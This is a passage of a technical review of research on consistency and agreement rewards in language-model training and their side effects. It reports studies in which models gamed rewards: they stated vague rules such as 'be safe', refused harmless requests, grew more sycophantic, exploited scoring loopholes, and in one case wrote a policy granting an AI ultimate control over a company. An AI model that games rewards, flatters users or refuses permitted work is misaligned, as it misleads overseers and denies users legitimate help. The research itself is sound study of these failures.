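Repeating the procedure could compound any increase in refusals. Irpan and colleagues recorded the targets once, from the original model. If a developer recorded new targets after each round, any extra refusals from the first round could become targets in the second.

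The best evidence about faulty targets comes from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers induced one of four faults in each of 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To induce sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems until the models also confirmed wrong ones.

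The table shows the change in each fault, in percentage points, for ACT and BCT. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| Induced fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on irrelevant features of restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

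The different starting models can explain why sycophancy rose in the deliberately flawed models but fell in DeepMind's. The DeepMind models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, so training them to copy those answers helped. The flawed models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so they learned to copy sycophantic answers. Sycophancy also rose less consistently with BCT than with ACT, falling in 35% of BCT runs and 10% of ACT runs.

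Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions.

### Why some faults grow and others shrink

Five of the seven methods generate new training answers, for example by sampling several and keeping the one the model is most confident in. Selecting good or bad answers seems to explain little of these methods' effects, since higher-scoring answers were hardly more or less misaligned than the rest. In a test on loophole-seeking, training on a single unselected sample worked about as well as training on the best of 16.

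The study therefore suggests that distribution shift is the main cause. The generated answers as a group differ from the model's usual answers, perhaps in style or in how the task is interpreted, and training on them makes the model's answers more like them, whichever ones the method selects.

This explanation fits the faults that shrank better than it fits sycophancy. When the researchers trained models on their own most probable answers, without scoring or selecting them, loophole-seeking fell by 7.1 points but sycophancy barely changed (−0.7). Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the method selected the most confident answer and by 7.8 when the model revised its own drafts, so choosing or refining the answers seemed to affect sycophancy.

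The researchers also noticed that sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while loophole-seeking took many forms. A reply that comes out nearly the same every time is easy to reinforce. Stock refusals and empty hedges are also repetitive, so they might be reinforced in the same way, but evasiveness was not one of the four faults the researchers induced.

In one result, however, the flawed models became, if anything, less inclined to refuse harmful requests after consistency training. Before the training, they almost never complied, scoring 0.003 on a test called StrongREJECT. Afterwards, the average score was 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

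### Losing harmless behaviour along with harmful behaviour

Matching a model's internal states can remove more than the developer intended. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with prompts containing up to 32 innocuous facts about a person, such as a birthplace or favourite hobby. Given enough of these facts, a model starts to answer as that person, which is a problem if the person is Hitler but not if it is Marie Curie.

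They trained a Gemma model to ignore facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures, of whom 20 were harmless. A judge model scored the replies to two questions about power and morality from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer replies. These are the averages with 32 facts in the prompt:

| Training | Answers as a harmful figure | Safety score, harmful figures | Answers as a harmless figure | Safety score, harmless figures |
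|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Matching MLP states | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Matching attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

The third method matches activity inside the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. It cut the score for harmless figures from 90 to 60, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer engage constructively with biographical context. All 20 harmless figures scored 60, which suggests the replies had become nearly uniform.

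They describe BCT as preserving harmless behaviour, but this holds only for the safety score. The BCT model also stopped answering as any harmless figure, and training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result. The model had learned to ignore this kind of context altogether. A user who asked it to answer as Marie Curie might find it evasive.

Some Gemma models express distress after a user rejects their answers many times, so in another experiment Gautam and colleagues used BCT to teach one to stay calm and keep engaging. The distress almost disappeared, but the share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 49% to 87%. The target answers all showed calm engagement, and the model extended that habit to requests it should have refused. The DeepMind experiment had the opposite side effect, because every target was a refusal and the model learned to refuse too much.

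### Matching behaviour to a stated rule

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested their earlier warning about trivial solutions in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that its description of its own behaviour matched what it did. The model stated a rule for a category of requests, such as those involving privacy, and separately answered a request from that category. A judge scored whether the answer followed the rule. Training could change the rules, the answers or both.

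Models trained with an agreement reward can easily get the reward by stating vague rules. Pres and colleagues report that models "would often collapse" to saying they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Almost any answer is compatible with that rule, so a user can't use it to predict what the model will do. This is the clearest case so far of an agreement reward producing vagueness, although Pres and colleagues give no figures for how often it happened.

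They made several changes to prevent it. Their prompt required concrete criteria, including what the model would and wouldn't write. They merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories, so that one general rule couldn't cover everything. They replaced the single judge with a jury of eight, given conflicting moral outlooks, and averaged the verdicts. This lowers the score of a vague rule, because jurors may disagree about whether an answer is "safe", but they should agree about whether it contains a passport number.

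With these safeguards, training made the rules much more informative. Another model read each rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or answer under that rule. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it should refuse. After training, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of the requests it should answer.

Some of the new rules were specific but did not address the user's question. When asked how it handled requests about its identity and human control over AI, the trained model said it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or committing physical harm. It then wrote a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's projects, and all eight jurors agreed that this followed the rule. Such a rule predicts the model's behaviour well because the model complies with nearly all other requests. But the rule is still evasive, and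 a check for vague wording would not detect that.

### Extra refusals as a way to match

A model can also easily be consistent by refusing every request, as long as it says that it does. To discourage this, Pres and colleagues added a second score, weighted at 0.4, that rewarded each answer for engaging with the request unless the rule called for a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples.

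Even so, in a test of 300 real user prompts, training the answers raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. (Another figure in the paper implies a starting rate of 3%.) Training both the rules and the answers raised them to 7%, and training only the rules caused no increase. The success rate of attacks on the model fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, which is a large gain in safety, but even a threefold rise in needless refusals is a serious drawback.

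The way the scores add up may explain why the safeguard wasn't enough. If all the jurors accept a refusal as following the rule but it gets nothing for engagement, its total is 1. A helpful answer with full marks for engagement needs a jury score above 0.6 to beat that. On a borderline request, where jurors disagree about the helpful answer, a refusal can still score higher.

In one example, a user wanted clever but harsh comebacks for a bullied character in a story. The model trained on its answers refused to write "harmful or offensive content" and offered gentler approaches. Every juror accepted this response. The version trained on both rules and answers wrote some assertive comebacks.

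The shift toward cautious answers may not be specific to agreement. After behaviour training, an outside model that had not seen the rule could predict whether Llama would refuse with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73.0%. Accuracy was higher, at 81.5%, for a comparison model rewarded for answers that a judge endorsed without reference to any stated rule. Pres and colleagues suggest that satisfying a vague rule pushes a model toward generic, well-behaved answers.

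The method also needs requests that test both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B complied with almost everything from the start, so its responses didn't show when its rules would require a refusal. A vague rule could therefore score as well as a precise one, and training improved the rules much less.

### A version where vagueness doesn't pay

The first half of the same study shows that agreement with one's own description needn't reward vagueness. The model learned to simulate 100 biased coins and then had to state each coin's probability of heads, p. If its simulated flips contained h heads and t tails, the score was

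$$\phi=\frac{h\ln p+t\ln(1-p)}{h+t}$$

The score is highest when the stated probability matches the model's simulated flips. For a coin that lands heads in 80% of those flips, stating 0.8 scores −0.50 and the noncommittal 0.5 scores −0.69. R² measures how closely the stated probabilities matched the simulated ones, and on ten coins held out from this training it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Training directly on the true probabilities of the other coins gave 0.62.

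This worked partly because Pres and colleagues trained only the descriptions and penalised changes to the flips. If both had been free to change, the model could have earned the maximum score of zero by making every coin land heads and stating a probability of 1, which is a constant answer but a precise one.

### Moral dilemmas

Contested questions may have no clean answer worth copying, and some hedging on them is reasonable. The Google DeepMind study *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that a model could become more consistent and blunter without its judgment improving. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each argued from five ethical viewpoints.

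The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then acted as its own judge and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Consistency affected the reward only through these ties, which depended on the judge's preferences and not on whether the model's verdicts matched each other. The study therefore doesn't directly test a reward for agreement between verdicts.

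| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model probably became blunt because the judge rewarded blunt wording. Words such as "must" and "should" earned more reward than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured, and the model used them much more after training. The model also became more consistent only when giving verdicts. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, their order affected its choice in 38.5% of comparisons, up from 29.9% before training.

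Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent (2.1% of verdicts changed) and almost never indirect (0.1%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from five. A hedge count would miss this form of evasion, because a model can call a dilemma irresolvable without hedging.

### Balance on political questions

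For political questions, the usual test compares how a model treats opposite sides. One prompt might ask for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and another for an essay opposing them. The essays should reach opposite conclusions, so the test measures whether they show equal effort and quality, not whether their answers match.

Two refusals are perfectly balanced by that standard, and so are two essays full of caveats. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, therefore uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics to score even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views and refusals separately. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, but Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet in only 28%. Opus refused 5% of the time and Sonnet 3%. Meta's Llama 4 was the least even-handed, at 66%, and refused the most, at 9%.

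OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It counts unjustified refusals as one of five kinds of bias; another is covering only one side. By its combined score, the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. But that score can improve even if refusals rise, as long as other kinds of bias fall enough, so anyone using such a test to check an agreement reward needs to see the refusal score separately.

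The 18-point gap between Opus and Sonnet in acknowledging the other side shows that two models can be almost equally balanced while writing quite different answers. It doesn't show that Opus was vaguer, because an answer can acknowledge the other side without hedging.

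## Separating the effect from preference and safety training

If a chat model becomes bland after training on an agreement reward, the reward may not be the cause. Most chat models have already learned from human preferences, which can narrow their answers, and from safety training, which can make them evasive. Other pressures discourage hedging and could hide an increase caused by the agreement reward. To isolate the reward's effect, a developer has to compare models that differ only in that reward.

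### Why preference training narrows answers

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text. Developers first train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible outcome of that last step is

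$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the model before this step and r is the predicted score. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in score become enormous differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Equal scores don't restore variety either. If two equally good answers start at 30% and 3%, the ratio between them stays at ten to one whatever β is.

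On this account, narrowing follows from the objective and would happen even with a perfect training algorithm. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to narrow to maximising the average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Narrowing can therefore happen without a reward for agreement. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit, using only a quality score for each answer. The model tended to recommend the same city repeatedly.

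*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported the first careful measurements. The study sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, both before and after RLHF. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests a general style that depends less on the input.

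But their measure based on contradictions between summaries barely changed, so a reward for avoiding contradictions would have scored the two models about the same. A stronger KL penalty also reduced diversity further, although the formula suggests it should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point. The formula describes the best possible outcome, which a real training run may not reach.

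### Raters' preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that some of the narrowing comes from the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper models the score as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality.

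Typical answers may be clearer, so some of this preference may not be bias. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Putting this score into the earlier formula shows what happens to answers that are equally useful:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

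Suppose a model initially gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the probability of the most typical answer rises to 66%. If α is four times β, it rises to 92%.

An exact-match agreement reward has much the same effect as the typicality bias in preference training. The agreement reward scores each answer by its current probability, and the typicality bias scores it by the logarithm of its original probability, so both favour whichever answer was already most common. A model that has been through preference training may therefore look as if it has already had some agreement training, and you can't tell from its outputs alone which of the two narrowed its range of answers.

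Models can often still produce the less typical answers. Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities they gave were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

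*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap between describing and choosing. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In a simpler case from the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 picked Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

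### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured the similarity of answers by comparing their embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

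A better baseline for these numbers is the rate for answers that express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that when two answers to the same request used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for all pairs under one sampling method, which is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas, so a real excess remains.

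Schaeffer and colleagues found that newer models still often give the same answer, with 80.5% of 750 time metaphors using a river. Rewording the request lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but didn't significantly increase the number of ideas. People also often compare time to a river, and nobody has yet made a sound comparison between them and the models.

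Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from shared training text, preference training or contamination with other models' outputs. Their study is therefore good evidence that current models repeat themselves, but not that preference training is the reason. A model can also become very repetitive without becoming vague or hedging more, because a cliché such as the river metaphor is still definite.

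### Which stage of training does the narrowing

To compare the stages, researchers need copies of one model saved after each stage, which the open model family Olmo 3 provides. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

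| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version became repetitive almost entirely during imitation training, before preference training began, so RLHF is the wrong explanation for it. Think's imitation examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Comparing the two versions doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct started from a Think model that had already learned from those two sources.

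*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that imitation and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity. Imitation doesn't always make a model's output less varied. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), its effect depends on the model and the data, and some models start out more varied than the text they are meant to match.

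Some loss of diversity is harmless, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making varied mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from other narrowing by looking only at correct answers. Among those, 57–64% of the narrowing remained on maths, but less than 10% remained on one set of coding problems.

The loss of diversity is more worrying on contested questions. On PRISM, which contains conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but the Instruct version's did so less, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of opinions as well as wording. The measure can't identify which opinions disappeared or distinguish a model that always takes one side from one that always says there are many views, though only the second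 would seem evasive to a user.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models matched the average rating less well where people disagreed or liked the answers about equally. Training on such a reward model may push a language model toward one answer when people would have been happy with several.

### Safety training and evasive answers

Preference training can also reward evasion directly. Anthropic trained an early assistant in 2022 on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that this assistant often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It behaved this way because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

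Their replacement used written principles and feedback from a model to judge harmlessness. It was meant to produce an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the subject. Human evaluators were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two harmless replies. Under the earlier instructions, evaluators only chose the more harmless reply, so an evasive one could win.

Models still refuse some harmless requests, and training on refusals can make them refuse more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals, ordinary preference training increased its refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests more than consistency training did. Training on refusals was therefore enough to cause over-refusal, even without an objective that compared the model's answers to two versions of a prompt.

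Cautious wording can be as insensitive to the user's needs as a refusal. *Wrong with Confidence* asked five models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Claiming to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher didn't reduce the number of safety caveats. Some of those caveats were surely useful, and the study didn't compare the models with versions that had no safety training, so the result is only a hint that safety training caused the excess caution.

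More recently, developers have moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training used for GPT-5 that is based on whether the answer is safe, not just whether the request looks harmful. On subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same facts can help or harm, the model can give a general answer and leave out dangerous detail. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer and more helpful.

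That is usually better for the user than a refusal. A model trained this way refuses less and gives coarse answers more often on sensitive subjects. If the same release also included an agreement reward, an evaluator who measured only specificity could easily blame that reward for vagueness that came from safety training. Testing ordinary factual questions separately from sensitive ones would help, since a safety policy gives no reason to replace the year a cinema opened with the decade.

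### Pressures in the other direction

Whether raters reward caution depends on the request and on their instructions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference data used to train models and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay with no new measurements, builds on this tendency to argue that RLHF rewards a confident manner whether or not the model has grounds for it. That claim is too general, because Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasion when the request was harmful.

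Tests can discourage hedging too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If two models have the same knowledge, but one guesses when it is unsure and the other expresses uncertainty, the one that guesses will score higher, and a developer who picks models by their scores will choose it.

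In the paper's example, a model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that knew only that the birthday is in autumn would have about a 1% chance of guessing the day, so under exam-style scoring a guess is worth about 0.01 points on average and "sometime in autumn" is worth nothing. A reward that only forbids contradictions would instead favor "sometime in autumn", because that answer is compatible with every autumn date the model might sample.

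*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The lack of credit matters less on SWE-bench, also on the list, because it requires working changes to software, where "I don't know" would seldom be useful.

Current behaviour partly fits the exam account. When *Wrong with Confidence* removed the subject of a question, models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time and otherwise answered anyway. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, and only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. But the models did ask in a third of cases, and nobody trained a comparison model on tests that reward abstaining. Test scores also affect a model only if a developer trains or selects for them.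 The argument that such scores reward guessing is sound, but how much they contribute to models' overconfidence is still a matter of inference.

These pressures can cancel out an agreement reward's effect on hedging. If the agreement reward raises hedging by five points and an exam-style accuracy reward in the same run lowers it by five, the hedging rate won't change.

### What happens when agreement training comes last

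A model whose range of answers has narrowed agrees with itself even before it is rewarded for consistency. On GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, majority voting over 16 answers raised the accuracy of the Olmo 3 base model by 24 points, but that of the finished Think model by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time on a single try. A fairer comparison is between two versions that both scored about 49% on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the version whose correct answers were more varied and seven for the other.

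Agreement training gets less signal from such a model. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, all eight rollouts match in 66% of groups, and the reward has no effect in those groups. If consistency is high after agreement training, most of it may therefore have been there before.

The inherited answer can also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of all the Olmo models because their most common answer was often the misconception. An exact-match reward would make that answer even more common.

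If earlier training has made a hedge or refusal the most common reply, that reply is the one an exact-match reward strengthens, since the starting distribution decides what grows. It also gets less resistance from the KL penalty. Moving all of a model's probability to a reply that starts at probability p costs

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

With a strong penalty (β = 0.5), switching entirely to a stock hedge incurs a penalty of 3.45 if the hedge's initial probability is 0.1%, but only 0.60 if it is 30%. Perfect agreement adds at most 1 to the reward, so switching lowers the total reward in the first case but might not in the second. Measuring the penalty from an already evasive model therefore helps preserve its evasiveness.

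How much of this chain has evidence behind it varies from link to link:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Later training makes a model's answers less varied | Demonstrated by comparing saved versions, though the responsible stage varies |
| Raters favour typical answers of equal correctness | Demonstrated in rating data |
| That preference is a major cause of narrowing | Inferred from the formula and the rating data |
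| Training only on refusals makes a model refuse harmless requests | Demonstrated, with and without a consistency objective |
| Majority-vote training strengthens refusals that are already common | Demonstrated for harmful requests |
| Agreement training strengthens hedges or evasions on ordinary factual questions | Inferred |
| Exam-style tests make models hedge less | Inferred from the incentive and from models' behaviour |

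### A comparison that separates the causes

The missing experiment would vary the starting model as well as the reward. A researcher could take one saved version from before preference and safety training and one from after, then train a copy of each with an agreement reward and another copy with random rewards. Suppose these were the hedging rates on questions the models could answer correctly:

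| Starting model | Random rewards | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference and safety training | 5% | 5% |
| After preference and safety training | 15% | 30% |

In these imaginary results, ten points of the 25-point rise appear without the agreement reward. The other 15 appear only when the reward is applied to a model that has already learned to hedge, so neither stage would have caused them alone. Someone who compared only the original model with the final one might attribute the whole rise to the reward.

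The starting model also mattered in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Induced sycophancy rose in Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions, so developers can't assume that later training stages such as instruction tuning always make the side effect worse.

Outside researchers could run the experiment with Olmo 3's saved versions, but most developers who build on someone else's chat model can't get its earlier versions. They can still run the test in the bottom row of the table, which will show whether their reward made the hedging worse but not where the model learned it.

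## Designing a reward that keeps answers specific

If an agreement reward has made a model vaguer, the developer can change the rule for what counts as agreement or add a second score that vague answers don't earn. Some of these changes don't require correct answers, but unless correct answers are used somewhere in the process, no reward can distinguish a true detail from a false one that the model repeats every time.

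### Tightening the agreement function

The first thing to try is requiring answers to give the same information, instead of only forbidding them from contradicting each other. This needs no labels, only a judge that checks whether each answer implies the other. On the cinema question, "the 1920s" would lose its perfect score, but the highest reward would then go to "1923", which is wrong because the cinema opened in 1925.

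A stricter rule still gives a stock refusal the highest reward if it is the most common reply. One possible fix is to measure agreement only among the rollouts that give an answer, and to give "I don't know" a fixed reward, say 0.3. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 55% of the time and otherwise gives the correct answer. Its answers all match, so each gets a reward of 1, more than it would get for abstaining. If its answers are spread evenly over ten different guesses, each matches only about a tenth of the others and gets a reward of about 0.1, less than it would get for abstaining.

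Both results are right. But a model that always makes the same mistake when it answers would also earn a reward of 1, so this rule can't replace an accuracy check. It would need testing before anyone relied on it.

### Adding a term for accuracy

The most dependable addition is a reward for matching a known answer, which stopped the chest X-ray model from answering "yes" to everything. How well this reward prevents vagueness depends on which answers the grader accepts. In the table, a correct answer earns 1 point on top of the no-contradiction rewards from the cinema example.

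| Answer | No contradiction only | Plus 1 for the exact year | Plus 1 for any true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "1925" | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| "the 1920s" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean reward | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

Only "1925" has a reward above the mean if the grader requires the exact year, but the decade still has the highest reward if the grader is lenient. In that case, the accuracy term does little to keep answers specific.

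The developer doesn't need a label for every question. If labelled and unlabelled questions look alike, a model that habitually evades questions or answers with a decade instead of a year will lose reward on the labelled ones. But labels on some questions can't correct the model's false belief about a different question.

An accuracy term also gives the model no reason to admit ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *TruthRL* on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, but abstentions fell from 7.7% to 0.2%, and 39.5% of responses were still wrong.

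### Paying for specificity

Without labels, a developer could instead reward answers for being specific. For example, they could multiply each answer's no-contradiction reward by 1 if it gives a year and by 0.5 if it gives a decade.

| Answer | Start | No contradiction | Weight | Weighted reward | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | 40% | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 43.6% |
| "1925" | 30% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
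| "the 1920s" | 30% | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 26.8% |

The mean reward is now 0.61, and only "1923" scores above it, so only that answer becomes more likely. This would happen whether or not "1923" was true. Here the specificity term has replaced a true but vague answer with "1923", which is false.

No single weight solves this. The decade becomes a less common answer at any weight below about 0.66 and a more common one at any weight above it, however likely "1923" is to be right. The developer would need a different weight for each question, and would have to know how reliable the model is on that question to choose it.

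When the correct answers are known, the same weights work well. If a correct year scores 1, a correct decade 0.5 and an error −1, a model that is sure of the decade gets the best expected score by giving the year only when the year has more than a 75% chance of being right. It is therefore safest to reward specificity only in correct answers.

### Paying for relevance

Long answers contain many claims, so a natural reward is the share of claims that are correct. But a model can raise this share by adding easy claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives an example from an early training run. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model said he was an immigration attorney, gave no details about his work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

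The paper's reward has three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the new answer}]$$

F is the number of claims that a web search supports, and T is the total number. The first part of the reward measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds μ if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model.

The first part invites padding. An answer with ten claims about Wildes, five of them correct, scores 5/11, or 0.45. Adding 30 correct facts about immigration law raises the score to 35/41, or 0.85, although the five errors remain. The detail term also rewards the added facts.

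The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the three parts and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
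| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both precision and the number of facts, but the judge liked those answers least. Rewarding relevance instead of detail raised precision by 23.1 points over the original model, and the judge still preferred the answers slightly more often than not. A developer who tracked only correct facts would have wrongly chosen the reward with the detail term.

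Like any count of facts, this reward gives a decade the same credit as a full date, so only the judge's preference discourages the model from replacing specific facts with vaguer ones. The judge used in training was the original 8-billion-parameter model, which may not detect that a day and month are missing.

Stricter scoring gives a model more reason to leave claims out. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point only if every claim was supported, and subtracted up to 0.2 if it contained little information. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is fully correct 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims 46% of the time. Cutting ten claims therefore raises the expected reward by 0.31 before the penalty, which is at most 0.2, so the model scores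 higher by cutting them.

The trained models gave shorter answers. On one set of biographies, Qwen3-4B's answers fell from 16.6 claims to 8.0, while the share that were fully correct rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. However, much of this improvement came from refusals, which counted as fully correct because they make no claims. The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to discourage short answers. One was to reward answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other was to reward the number of claims directly, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

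### Paying for coverage of what the model knows

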